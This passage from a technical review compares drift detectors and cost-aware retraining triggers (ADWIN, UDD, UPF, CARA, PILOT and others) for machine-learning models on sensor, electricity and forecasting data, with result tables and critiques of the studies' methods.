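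Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill compared error-based detectors on both sensor data sets in 2022. Their detector, ADDM, treats a model's errors as a time series and predicts each error from earlier ones. It fits two linear formulas, one for when a recent error was below a threshold and one for when it was above. ADDM signals drift when the errors move from one of these regimes to the other.

ADDM also has its own way of updating the model. It trains a new model on recent data and averages it with the old one, giving the new model the weight

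w = max(Q₀, Qₜ) / (Q₀ + Qₜ)

Q₀ and Qₜ are the third quartiles of the errors before and after the drift, the values that a quarter of the errors exceed. If the third quartile rises from 1 to 3, the new model gets a weight of 0.75 and the old one 0.25. The new model's weight is never below 0.5. Giving the old model some weight could reduce the damage when the new one has learned from too little data.

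The table gives the average loss for five of the eight detectors, with the number of retrainings in brackets. The loss is the mean squared error for air quality and the cross-entropy for gas. Cross-entropy is high when a model gives the true class a low probability.

| Detector | Air quality | Gas sensor |
|---|---|---|
| ADDM | 0.007 (5) | 1.890 (7) |
| ADWIN | 0.020 (0) | 1.727 (21) |
| DDM | 0.014 (4) | 1.714 (41) |
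| KSWIN | 0.011 (6) | 1.690 (42) |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.016 (7) | 1.724 (37) |

On the air quality data, ADWIN raised no alarm and had the highest loss of the eight detectors. Retraining seems to have helped here, although it did harm in the experiments of Baier and colleagues. However, Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill average the loss only over the stretches of data that follow each detector's alarms. This means they score detectors on different data, and a detector could get a low loss just because its alarms came before easy stretches. For the same reason, these losses are not comparable with UDD's scores.

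Another problem with the gas results is that the retrained models were hardly better than uniform guessing, as measured by cross-entropy, so the differences between detectors mean little. A classifier that gives each of the six gases a probability of one sixth has a cross-entropy of ln 6 ≈ 1.79, if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual. ADDM's loss is higher than that, and the other detectors' losses are only slightly lower.

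Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill describe UDD but did not include it in the experiment, so their results do not show whether errors or uncertainty are the better signal. The results do add some doubt about whether retraining always hurts on the air-quality data.

### Do better uncertainty estimates give better triggers?

In 2023 Winter and colleagues examined whether the method of estimating uncertainty matters, a question the UDD experiments had left open. They used seven of the eight classification streams, leaving out KDDCUP99, and trained and retrained the models as in UDD.

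They compared a single softmax output, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of three networks, SWAG and *activation shaping* (ASH). ASH was designed to recognise inputs unlike the training data. It makes one prediction per input, like the plain network, but first sets the weakest 60% of the signals in one of the last layers to zero.

The table gives the MCC, with the number of retrainings in brackets. The last two columns cover all seven streams:

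| Method | Gas sensor | Electricity | Average MCC | Total retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax | 0.455 (36) | 0.424 (11) | 0.423 | 144 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 (55) | 0.421 (10) | 0.422 | 170 |
| Ensemble | 0.492 (50) | 0.405 (10) | 0.417 | 157 |
| SWAG | 0.460 (52) | 0.419 (7) | 0.426 | 167 |
| ASH | 0.459 (35) | 0.438 (10) | 0.421 | 143 |

The averages differ by less than 0.01. The single softmax output came second, with fewer retrainings than all the others except ASH. On the gas data, it triggered 36 retrainings and dropout triggered 55, with nearly the same MCC. An operator who already has a classifier can therefore try a softmax trigger without changing the network.

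SWAG's small lead comes from two insect streams. On the incremental stream, for example, it had an MCC of 0.301, while the others had between 0.231 and 0.241. But SWAG also reached 0.301 there with evenly spaced retraining, so its uncertainty did not improve the timing. Its averaged predictions were probably better than the other networks'.

The study does not include ADWIN on errors, so it can show that several uncertainty estimates work about equally well, but not that any works as well as errors do.

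### Why calibration mattered so little

SWAG was clearly the best calibrated method on six of the seven streams, but this brought no consistent benefit. ADWIN reacts to changes in average uncertainty, not its level, so a model's uncertainty estimates can be poorly calibrated without affecting the alarms.

Suppose a badly calibrated model reports a·U + b whenever a well-calibrated one would report an uncertainty of U. The constant b shifts the averages of both parts of ADWIN's window equally, so it has no effect. The factor a multiplies the difference between them and also the first term of the variance-based cut, but not the second term, so a very small a can still hide a drift. Take 2,000 values on each side, δ = 0.002, a standard deviation of 0.25 and a rise of 0.10 in average uncertainty:

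| Reported uncertainty | Difference | Cut | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.100 | 0.054 | Yes |
| Half the correct value | 0.050 | 0.032 | Yes |
| A tenth of the correct value | 0.010 | 0.014 | No |

A model can therefore understate its uncertainty by half without causing the detector to miss this drift. Winter and colleagues also chose δ separately for each stream, which can partly compensate for a difference in scale.

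This reasoning applies only to calibration errors that affect all uncertainties alike. If a network is overconfident specifically on the inputs that drift introduces, the rise in uncertainty may disappear, and changing δ cannot restore it. The expected calibration error may barely change in this case because it averages over all predictions.

### Does uncertainty choose good times to retrain?

Winter and colleagues also checked whether the timing of the alarms mattered. They took the number of retrainings that SWAG had triggered on each stream and repeated the experiment with the same number at evenly spaced and at random times:

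| Data set | Retrainings | Timed by uncertainty | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensor | 52 | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.380 |
| Electricity | 7 | 0.419 | 0.346 | 0.351 |
| Rialto | 52 | 0.540 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| Insects, abrupt | 6 | 0.514 | 0.459 | 0.484 |
| Insects, incremental | 4 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.293 |
| Insects, incremental and abrupt | 25 | 0.445 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| Insects, recurring | 21 | 0.302 | 0.344 | 0.320 |

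Retraining triggered by uncertainty worked clearly better than evenly spaced retraining on gas, electricity and the abrupt insect stream, but clearly worse on two other insect streams. Its deficit on Rialto is only 0.015, but the scores varied so little between runs that chance is an unlikely explanation. The five runs used the same streams with different random seeds, so they show how repeatable a result is on one stream, not whether it would hold on another.

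The average MCC was 0.426 with uncertainty-based retraining, 0.411 with evenly spaced retraining and 0.404 with retraining at random times. Without any retraining, SWAG's average was 0.293. Evenly spaced retraining, which needs no monitoring, therefore achieved almost nine tenths of the improvement from uncertainty-based retraining.

Results on the insect streams suggest that uncertainty helps most when drift is sudden. Retraining triggered by uncertainty did better than evenly spaced retraining where the temperature changed suddenly and equally well where it rose slowly. It did worse where the temperature rose slowly in repeated cycles and where slow and sudden changes were mixed. ADWIN detects slow drift late, while evenly spaced retraining keeps updating the model as the temperature rises. Four streams from one laboratory cannot prove this pattern, and Baier and colleagues found that UDD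 did better than even spacing on all four.

The two studies also differ in how much timing helped on the gas data. Retraining triggered by uncertainty beat evenly spaced retraining by 0.015 MCC in the first study and by 0.073 in the second. Most of this difference comes from the evenly spaced control, which had an MCC of 0.469 with 39 retrainings in the first study but only 0.387 with 52 in the second. The second study used SWAG instead of dropout, and other details of the networks may also have differed.

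On the stream with slow and sudden temperature changes, SWAG scored 0.445, while the other four methods scored between 0.518 and 0.531 with about as many retrainings. Winter and colleagues compared only SWAG with evenly spaced retraining, so its loss may reflect a weakness of SWAG more than of uncertainty in general.

Their tuning may also have favoured the uncertainty trigger. They chose settings such as the number of SWAG samples by comparing scores on the same full streams they later reported results on. An operator could not do this because the later data would not exist yet. The controls then used SWAG settings that had done well when uncertainty decided the timing of retraining.

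### Newer tests with disagreement between models

Both studies used small networks and are several years old. More recent work has tested related signals instead of repeating the comparison. Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, monitored disagreement within an ensemble of 100 models.

Their detector works as follows:

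1. Split each new batch of data into an earlier and a later half.
2. Let the ensemble predict a label for every case, and flip these labels.
3. Make two copies of the ensemble. Train one on the flipped labels of the earlier half and the other on those of the later half.
4. Measure how often each pair of models within a copy disagrees.
5. Signal drift if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds that the two copies have different patterns of disagreement.

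The flipped labels contradict what the models have learned, and how much disagreement they cause depends on how easily the models can change their predictions on the new data. If the two halves come from the same conditions, the effect should be similar in both copies.

Sá Neves and colleagues tested this on synthetic streams with five drifts each. With neural networks, disagreement detected gradual drift sooner than ADWIN applied to errors on all ten streams in their results table. On SEA0, one of the SEA streams, the average delay was 843 cases with disagreement and 4,017 with ADWIN. Across the gradual streams, disagreement raised 24 false alarms and ADWIN raised 12.

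Abrupt drift reversed both results. ADWIN on errors was faster on six of the ten streams, but it raised 25 false alarms, compared with 14 for disagreement. The comparison is rough because the ADWIN figures don't separate neural networks from trees.

Disagreement worked poorly with ensembles of decision trees that grow as data arrive. On one stream with gradual drift, it raised 15 false alarms, while ADWIN applied to errors raised one. Sá Neves and colleagues attribute this to how these trees learn. A neural network can adjust all its weights in response to a new batch, but a tree mostly adds new branches and keeps its old splits, so disagreement is a poor measure of what the trees could still learn.

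Like UDD, the detector needs no true labels for its test. But the ensemble it monitors learns from labelled data, and learns faster when its current error is high. Labels can therefore affect the disagreement indirectly, which is not possible for UDD between retrainings. The experiment measured only delays and alarms, not the accuracy of retrained models, so it does not show whether faster detection would improve predictions on real sensor or electricity data.

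## Can a forecast of future accuracy show whether retraining pays?

Even when an alarm is fast and accurate, the operator must decide whether to retrain, because the alarm does not show how many errors a new model would prevent or whether preventing them is worth the cost.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of a real estate firm that uses a model to predict house prices. Suppose prices change for studio apartments but not for mansions, and the firm's customers ask only about mansions. A detector that monitors errors on all recent sales could correctly detect the change, but retraining would hardly improve the predictions customers receive.

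A detector such as ADWIN also raises the same alarms whether a retraining costs as much as ten errors or ten thousand. When Sadeghian and colleagues compared policies on 13 streams, the policies that retrained frequently did best at low costs. On four of the streams, their own more cautious policy did better at higher costs than periodic retraining, retraining on alarms or never retraining, but only within a limited range of ρ on each stream.

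An operator could adjust δ to suit the cost, but no formula gives the best δ for a given ρ. A more direct approach is to forecast the costs of retraining and of waiting, then choose the option with the lower forecast cost.

### The total cost of a retraining schedule

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, divide time into T periods, each with its own batch of predictions. In each period the operator either retrains or keeps the current model. The expected cost of a schedule is

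C = ρ × number of retrainings + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

where eₜ is the expected error rate in period t of the model then in use. The paper writes α for ρ and divides by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, not by the cost of a single error. With 2,000 predictions per period, ρ = 0.1 therefore means that a retraining costs as much as 200 errors.

A rough calculation can sometimes rule out retraining. Let L be the largest difference in error rate between two models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule contains at most T − √(ρ/L) retrainings. With T = 8 periods, L = 0.02 and ρ = 1, this is 8 − √50 ≈ 0.93, which is less than one, so the operator should never retrain. The bound is loose, and L has to be estimated. On one artificial data set, the bound ruled out retraining only above ρ = 0.96, although retraining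 stopped being worthwhile at about ρ = 0.5.

### How UPF makes a decision

Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary from the payment service where some of the researchers work, explains that future error rates are the only unknown in the cost formula. The Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF) therefore forecasts them:

1. Train a model on each past batch of labelled data and measure its error rate on every later batch. Seven past batches give 21 such measurements.
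2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from four numbers: the period in which the model was trained, the period in which it is tested, the gap between them, and how far the average inputs moved between the two latest batches.
3. Use the regression to predict error rates in the remaining periods, both for the current model and for models that do not exist yet.
4. Turn each prediction into a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Its mean is the predicted error rate, and its variance shows how uncertain the forecast is.
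5. Work out the distribution of the total cost if the operator retrains now and if the operator keeps the current model. Both calculations assume that UPF will follow the same rule in later periods.
6. Compare the 95% quantiles of the two distributions, which are the values that the total cost has a 95% chance of not exceeding. Retrain if the quantile for retraining is lower.

After each period, UPF adds the newly measured error rates and refits the regression. The regression has to be simple because it has so few training examples.

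UPF allows for uncertainty about a model's future accuracy, while UDD responds to changes in the uncertainty of individual predictions. Suppose a gas classifier gives its top choice a probability of 60% on every reading and is wrong 40% of the time, month after month. Its predictive uncertainty is high, but its future error rate is easy to forecast. Another classifier might give its top choice a high probability on every reading, yet its future accuracy is hard to forecast because nobody knows how fast its sensors will age.

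### An example with three periods

Suppose three periods remain, each with 1,000 predictions, and a retraining costs as much as 200 errors, so ρ = 0.2. The regression forecasts these error rates:

| Model | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Retrained in period 1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Retrained in period 2 | – | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Retrained in period 3 | – | – | 0.12 |

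If the operator retrains now and then keeps the new model, the expected total is 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.62. If the operator waits, the best plan is to retrain in period 2, for a total of 0.20 + 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.66. Never retraining gives 0.78, so retraining now has the lowest expected total. At ρ = 0.4, however, the total for retraining now would rise to 0.82, and keeping the current model throughout would be better.

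If every forecast has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the forecast errors are independent, the sum of three forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √3 ≈ 0.052. Its 95% quantile is then about 0.09 above the expected total. At ρ = 0.2, this quantile is 0.71 for retraining now and 0.75 for waiting, so accounting for this uncertainty does not change the decision.

The quantile can change the decision if forecasts are less certain for new models than for the current one. With a standard deviation of 0.01 for the current model and 0.08 for any new model, the quantile is 0.85 for retraining now and 0.81 for keeping the current model throughout. UPF's rule would then keep the current model, even though retraining has the lower expected cost.

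As published, though, UPF uses the same variance for all its forecasts and treats them as independent. Both options add up the same number of forecasts, so their totals have the same variance, and their safety margins can differ only through the slight asymmetry of the Beta distribution. The error bars are also no wider for distant periods than for the next one, although distant forecasts are presumably less reliable.

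### CARA, the main rival

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis had already proposed a cost-aware trigger, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA). Instead of forecasting future error rates, it estimates how much the current model has suffered from getting old. It distinguishes labelled *data* from *queries*, the unlabelled cases for which users want predictions. The estimated loss on a query q is

ψ(q) = average over recent data of [similarity of q to x × loss on x]

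where x is a labelled case, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Errors on cases similar to the query therefore count most.

Suppose a model sorts homes into price bands, and the recent data consists of two mansions and two studios. For a query about a mansion, the similarity is 0.9 to each mansion and 0.1 to each studio. If the model is wrong about only the two studios, the estimated loss is (0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.05. If it is wrong about only the two mansions, the estimated loss is (0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.45.

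Loss can be high because customers have started asking about homes that are hard to price, and retraining may not help with that. CARA therefore also computes the loss for the same queries using the model's training data, and subtracts it from the first loss. The sum of these differences over all queries is the *staleness cost*. The operator has to state the cost of retraining in the same units. If training takes 5 seconds and the operator would accept 30 errors to save a second, the retraining cost is 150.

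CARA has three variants:

- The *threshold* variant retrains when the current staleness cost exceeds a threshold.
- The *cumulative* variant retrains when the staleness costs since the last retraining add up to more than a threshold.
- The *periodic* variant retrains at fixed intervals.

Each variant uses past data to find the threshold or interval with the lowest total cost, and keeps that setting afterwards.

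On electricity prices, averaged over a range of retraining costs, CARA's threshold variant retrained 2.4 times, DDM 11.6 times and ADWIN 20 times. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared each method's total cost with that of the best possible schedule, chosen using all future data. CARA's total was 8% higher, DDM's 157% and ADWIN's 286%. Never retraining was only 17% higher, so most of the detectors' extra cost came from retraining when it wasn't worth it.

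These totals favour CARA because they use the staleness cost that CARA is designed to minimise, not the errors it made on queries. Its average accuracy on the electricity data was 68%, below ADWIN's 72% and DDM's 73%. CARA was more accurate than the detectors mainly where the retraining cost was low and CARA retrained often.

Regol and colleagues object that CARA assumes the task stays equally difficult. If sensor readings become noisier, for example, the model makes more errors than it did on its training data, and CARA counts the increase as staleness even if a new model would do no better. If new models are getting worse too, UPF can in principle learn this from past models. It can also update its forecasts as results come in, whereas CARA's thresholds stay fixed.

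### Results on seven data sets

Regol and colleagues compared the two methods with drift detectors on five real and two artificial data sets. They cut each into short sequences of 15 batches. The first seven served as history, and the trigger decided once in each of the remaining eight whether to retrain. They ran ten trials per data set, but only three for the wildlife photos, which needed much larger models.

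They tested ten values of ρ, from zero up to the point where perfect foresight no longer retrains. The area under the curve of total cost against ρ summarises the results, and lower is better. The table shows ADWIN at a significance level of 5% and, for each data set, the CARA variant that did best:

| Data set | ADWIN at 5% | Best CARA variant | UPF | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.810 | 2.715 | 2.578 | 2.422 |
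| Airline delays | 2.635 | 2.275 | 2.287 | 2.230 |
| Wildlife photos | 3.737 | 3.753 | 3.050 | 2.497 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.1298 | 0.1294 | 0.1293 | 0.1275 |
| Game reviews | 0.3217 | 0.3202 | 0.3189 | 0.3170 |
| Gauss (artificial, virtual drift) | 0.4533 | 0.3841 | 0.3829 | 0.3724 |
| Circles (artificial, real drift) | 0.0753 | 0.0726 | 0.0668 | 0.0627 |

UPF came first on every data set except the airline data, where CARA was slightly better. UPF beat CARA by 19% on the photos, 8% on Circles and 5% on electricity, but by less than 0.5% on the other three.

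Small differences between the methods are weak evidence, because UPF's own scores varied between experiments in the same paper. On the airline data they ranged from 2.269 to 2.309, so CARA's lead of 0.011 could be due to chance. On the Yelp data UPF led by 0.0001, but its score was 0.1293 in one experiment and 0.1175 in two others. The ten trials also overlap. The electricity data fills only 22 batches of 2,000 cases, so any two sequences of 15 batches share at least eight batches.

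Results for two values of ρ on the electricity data show how UPF adapts to cost:

| Trigger | Retrainings at ρ = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings at ρ = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN at 5% | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA, cumulative | 0.33 | 2.68 | 0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained once on average whether the retraining cost was high or low. UPF almost never retrained when the cost was high and retrained 2.5 times on average when it was low. At the low cost, a schedule with perfect foresight had more than twice as many retrainings as UPF and reached 83% accuracy, compared with UPF's 75%.

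At ρ = 0.9, neither CARA nor perfect foresight ever retrained, yet their total costs were 2.78 and 2.68. Identical policies should have the same total cost on the same data, so the methods were probably scored on different runs. The 0.10 difference is as large as UPF's lead over CARA at that value of ρ.

### How much simpler policies would achieve

The comparison does not include a policy of never retraining. That policy's score does not depend on ρ, so the figures at ρ = 0.9 imply that it would score about 2.7 on the electricity data, where lower is better. This beats ADWIN's 2.810 and is about the same as CARA's 2.715. UPF scores 2.578, a modest improvement over never retraining.

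Retraining in every period is the other extreme. At ρ = 0.1, perfect foresight had a cost of 0.56 from retraining and 1.37 from errors. If retraining in all eight periods led to no more errors than that, its total cost would be at most 1.37 + 0.8 = 2.17, less than UPF's 2.24. By the same estimate, always retraining when ρ is below 0.16 and never retraining otherwise would score about 2.6 over the whole range, close to UPF. Finding that cut-off in advance would be difficult, but much of UPF's advantage over the detectors may come simply from taking ρ into account.

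A detector can also account for cost if the operator tunes it for each value of ρ. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) simulates this with CUSUM, a test that adds up deviations much as Page-Hinkley does. Policies that use regression to estimate the benefit of retraining did much better than a tuned schedule, but no better than tuned CUSUM. The paper's own policy retrains when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the cost of retraining. When retraining cost very little, this policy beat tuned CUSUM in only 26 of 72 settings.

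### ADWIN monitored labels, not errors

In the experiments of Regol and colleagues, ADWIN checked for changes in the distribution of labels, which in the electricity data meant changes in how often prices rose. It could therefore miss a large drop in the model's accuracy or detect a change that did not hurt the model. UPF's lead in these experiments does not show that it would beat ADWIN if ADWIN monitored the model's errors. In *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2026), ADWIN monitored errors, and neither UPF nor CARA consistently beat ADWIN or periodic retraining.

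Regol and colleagues also slightly modified CARA, using its estimate of the current loss without subtracting the loss on the training data. This fits their cost formula, which counts all errors, not just those due to the model's age, but their results don't show how the original CARA would have done.

### What UPF needs to know in advance

UPF needs a history of trained models and their accuracy on later data. A company that retrains regularly may already have this history, but the operator of a new model does not. The total costs above exclude training the seven models in the history. At ρ = 0.9, training them just for UPF would cost 6.3, more than twice UPF's total for the eight periods that follow.

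A shorter history may be enough. With four past batches instead of seven, UPF had the lowest cost on five of six data sets. With two, CARA's cost was 2.6% lower than UPF's on electricity but 2.7 times as high on Gauss.

Regol and colleagues also tested whether the error bars help. They compared the usual 95% quantile with the 50% quantile, which ignores the spread of the forecasts. The 95% quantile lowered costs by 0.3% to 4.2% on five of six data sets and raised them by 0.7% on the sixth, electricity. The largest gain was on the airline data, which is hard to explain if both quantiles have nearly the same safety margin.

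Forecast quality mattered only moderately. Regol and colleagues replaced the regression with one that overfitted past data, and added random noise to the error rates it learned from. On the electricity data, this raised UPF's score from 2.591 to 2.639 (lower is better), still well below ADWIN's 2.810. The forecasts were least useful on the game reviews, where accuracy followed no regular pattern. When the penalty for retraining was low, UPF retrained about as often as a method with perfect foresight but at the wrong times, and did worse than methods that retrained more often.

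The operator must also supply ρ, which is often hard to estimate. In a test on the game reviews, UPF's cost rose by more than 1% only when the assumed ρ was far from the true one, and overestimates did more harm than underestimates. However, the choice of trigger makes little difference on this data set, where even ADWIN, which ignores ρ, had a cost only 1.5% higher than perfect foresight. A wrong ρ could do more harm on data where the timing of retraining matters more.

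## Which trigger works best when forecasting sensor readings and exchange rates?

Kwak and colleagues ran ADWIN on the model's errors and compared it with UPF, CARA, KSWIN and simpler policies on forecasts of sensor readings, electricity use, traffic and exchange rates. On average, ADWIN and UPF both ranked behind periodic retraining and PILOT, a trigger that Kwak and colleagues designed. ADWIN had a lower error than UPF in 15 of 24 cases. UPF beat ADWIN in the experiments of Regol and colleagues, but ADWIN monitored labels instead of errors in those experiments.

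### Eight data sets, three models and one way to retrain

Four of the data sets contain load and temperature readings from two electricity transformers. ETTh1 and ETTh2 have hourly readings, and ETTm1 and ETTm2 have readings from the same transformers every 15 minutes. The other four contain hourly electricity use (321 series), hourly road traffic (862 series), weather measurements every ten minutes (21 series) and daily exchange rates (8 series).

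The three forecasting models are DLinear (a linear model), iTransformer (a Transformer) and TimesNet (a convolutional network). Each reads the last 96 values of every series and predicts the next 96, which cover one day for the 15-minute readings, four days for hourly data and 96 days for exchange rates. The triggers can use a forecast's error only after all 96 values have arrived, so the errors they use for exchange rates come from forecasts made at least 96 days earlier.

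The first 60% or 70% of each data set was used to train the forecasting model. Two smaller parts were then used to train PILOT and tune the other policies, and the last 20% was used for testing. Every policy started from the same trained model. Each retraining started from the model's current weights and used the latest 1,000 time steps.

| Policy | Settings tried |
|---|---|
| Periodic | Every 50, 100 or 200 steps |
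| ADWIN on squared errors | δ of 0.002, 0.01 or 0.05 |
| KSWIN on squared errors | Significance level of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.05 |
| CARA | Threshold or cumulative variant, with the threshold fixed at 0.05 |
| UPF | Retraining cost of 0.05, 0.5 or 1 |
| PILOT | None; the same settings throughout |

The main score is the MSE on the test data, which does not penalize retraining, although Kwak and colleagues break ties in favor of fewer retrainings when they count PILOT's wins. The lack of a penalty puts UPF and CARA at a disadvantage, because both try to avoid retraining when the benefit does not justify it. CARA also normally chooses its threshold from past data, but here the threshold was fixed.

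Retraining took little time in these experiments. On ETTm2, 35 retrainings took 7 seconds in total with DLinear and 102 seconds with TimesNet. The data also needed no manual labeling, since the value being forecast is later observed.

### How PILOT decides

PILOT uses a small neural network to predict whether the forecasting model's errors are about to rise:

1. Run the forecasting model on the second part of the data without retraining it, and record its errors.
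2. For each time step, subtract the average squared error over the last 48 hours from the average over the next 48 hours. This difference is what the small network has to predict.
3. Describe each of the latest 24 steps by five numbers: the average signed, absolute and squared errors, and two averages of past errors over 20 steps.
4. Train the network to predict the difference from these numbers.
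5. In use, retrain when the prediction is more than one standard deviation above its running mean, but not within 100 hours of the last retraining.

If the average squared error was 0.40 over the last 48 hours and will be 0.55 over the next 48, the difference is 0.15. UPF also looks ahead, but it forecasts the errors of both the current model and a retrained one. PILOT uses only the current model's errors, so it may trigger retraining when unpredictable weather is about to raise the errors of any model.

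### Average ranks

The table gives each policy's average rank over the eight data sets. A rank of 1 would mean the policy had the lowest error on every data set. The last column gives the average number of retrainings over all data sets and models.

| Policy | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.92 | 18 |
| Periodic | 2.73 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 21 |
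| ADWIN | 4.13 | 3.21 | 3.71 | 12 |
| KSWIN | 3.81 | 5.13 | 3.58 | 30 |
| UPF | 4.15 | 4.92 | 3.73 | 15 |
| CARA | 4.85 | 4.73 | 4.90 | 9 |
| No retraining | 6.33 | 4.35 | 6.17 | 0 |

ADWIN performed almost as well as periodic retraining while retraining about half as often. With iTransformer, ADWIN ranked slightly above periodic retraining, while KSWIN, UPF and CARA all ranked below never retraining.

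With DLinear and iTransformer, PILOT's lead over every rival is statistically significant. With TimesNet, it is significant only against CARA and no retraining. The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest because the tests treat the 24 results per model as independent. Those results come from three random seeds on each of eight data sets, and four of the data sets describe the same two electrical transformers.

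Ranks also don't show how small many of the differences are. With DLinear, PILOT's error was within 1.2% of the error from periodic retraining on every data set. The gaps were larger with iTransformer, where PILOT's error was 6% lower on ETTm1 and 13% higher on exchange rates.

Some of the benefit of retraining may be unrelated to drift. On ETTm1, the best policy reduced the error by 2% with DLinear, 22% with iTransformer and 27% with TimesNet. If the data had changed enough to make old models useless, DLinear should have gained more. *Black-Mamba* (Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta, 2026) checked the same eight data sets for drift and found a material amount only in exchange rates and traffic. iTransformer and TimesNet may simply have needed more training, in which case the timing of their retraining mattered less.

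### Did the triggers anticipate rising errors?

Kwak and colleagues also checked whether retrainings coincided with periods of worsening, when the average error of a never-retrained model was about to exceed its recent level. They used four measures:

- *Precision* is the share of retrainings that fell in such a period.
- *Hit rate* is the share of periods of worsening that contained at least one retraining.
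- *Need* is the average size of the coming increase at the moments of retraining, on a normalised scale.
- *Lag rank* compares how soon the policies retrained after a period began, and lower is better.

| Policy | Precision | Hit rate | Need | Lag rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT | 0.707 | 0.468 | 0.356 | 2.43 |
| Periodic | 0.482 | 0.417 | 0.091 | 3.53 |
| ADWIN | 0.518 | 0.243 | 0.113 | 3.73 |
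| KSWIN | 0.514 | 0.574 | 0.088 | 2.66 |
| UPF | 0.437 | 0.353 | 0.052 | 4.04 |
| CARA | 0.588 | 0.233 | 0.255 | 4.61 |

Periodic retraining doesn't use the data to decide when to retrain, so its precision of 0.482 is a rough baseline for the other triggers. ADWIN's precision was slightly higher and UPF's was slightly lower.

ADWIN caught 24% of the periods of worsening and UPF caught 35%, but hit rates depend heavily on how often a policy retrains. Dividing each policy's hit rate by its average number of retrainings gives 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points per retraining. UPF's higher hit rate is therefore partly due to its extra retrainings.

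These measures favour PILOT because its network learns to predict worsening as the measures define it. They can also penalise a correct alarm. Suppose the squared error jumps from 0.3 to 0.5 and stays there. If ADWIN raises an alarm three days later, the error averages 0.5 both before and after the alarm, so the alarm counts as imprecise even though retraining might help.

Even perfect knowledge of future increases in error would not be enough to choose the best times to retrain. Kwak and colleagues tried a trigger that used the true future increase in error instead of the network's prediction. With TimesNet, its error was 2.6% higher than PILOT's on average, and it did worse on seven of the eight data sets. They suggest that the network filters out noise in the target. Another possible explanation is that errors often rise for reasons that retraining cannot fix.

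### A control that conflicts with the main results

To isolate the effect of timing, Kwak and colleagues retrained DLinear as often as PILOT did but at evenly spaced times. PILOT had a lower error on seven of eight data sets, and even spacing did worse than never retraining on four. This looks like strong evidence for PILOT's timing until one compares it with periodic retraining, which is evenly spaced too. The table gives the MSE for five data sets, with the number of retrainings in brackets:

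| Data set | No retraining | Periodic | Evenly spaced control | PILOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.4572 | 0.4514 (16) | 0.5619 (17) | 0.4501 (17) |
| ETTh2 | 0.2343 | 0.2184 (16) | 0.2395 (14) | 0.2185 (14) |
| ETTm2 | 0.1756 | 0.1603 (35) | 0.1782 (22) | 0.1598 (22) |
| Exchange rates | 0.0888 | 0.0785 (7) | 0.0879 (23) | 0.0776 (23) |
| Traffic | 0.6546 | 0.6416 (17) | 0.6416 (16) | 0.6410 (16) |

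On ETTh1, the control's error was 24% higher than periodic retraining's, although the two policies differ by only about one retraining. Either the control's procedure differed in some other way, or the results depend heavily on the exact retraining dates. If the dates matter that much, a single schedule is a poor control, and PILOT's own dates may have been lucky. An average over many random schedules would be more informative.

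### Exchange rates

The exchange-rate results depend mostly on the forecasting model and on how often each policy retrained. The table again gives the MSE, with the average number of retrainings in brackets:

| Policy | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.0888 | 0.0939 | 0.1828 |
| UPF | 0.0888 (0) | 0.0939 (1) | 0.1828 (0) |
| ADWIN | 0.0844 (1) | 0.0923 (2) | 0.1702 (4.3) |
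| CARA | 0.0782 (4) | 0.1039 (8.3) | 0.1659 (5) |
| Periodic | 0.0785 (7) | 0.1000 (7) | 0.1680 (7) |
| KSWIN | 0.0785 (13) | 0.1085 (13) | 0.1656 (13) |
| PILOT | 0.0776 (23) | 0.1125 (20.7) | 0.1659 (9) |

Retraining helped DLinear and TimesNet, and four or five retrainings gave most of the benefit. With iTransformer, ADWIN's two retrainings gave the best result in the table, and every policy that retrained seven times or more did worse than never retraining. PILOT retrained most often and had the highest error, 20% above that of the original model.

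With iTransformer, retraining when ADWIN detected drift gave an error only 1.7% lower than never retraining. The difference is larger than the variation between random seeds, but it comes from two retrainings on one stream, and retraining on two other dates might have worked just as well.

UPF probably retrains so rarely because of its cost settings. Kwak and colleagues adapted it from classification by replacing the error rate with the MSE. Periodic retraining lowered DLinear's MSE by about 0.01. If UPF still weighs such reductions against the retraining cost as the original method does, a retraining has to keep the MSE 0.01 lower for five periods to justify the lowest cost they tried, and for 50 periods to justify the middle one. Given those costs, UPF may have been right to wait, but the score doesn't reflect this.

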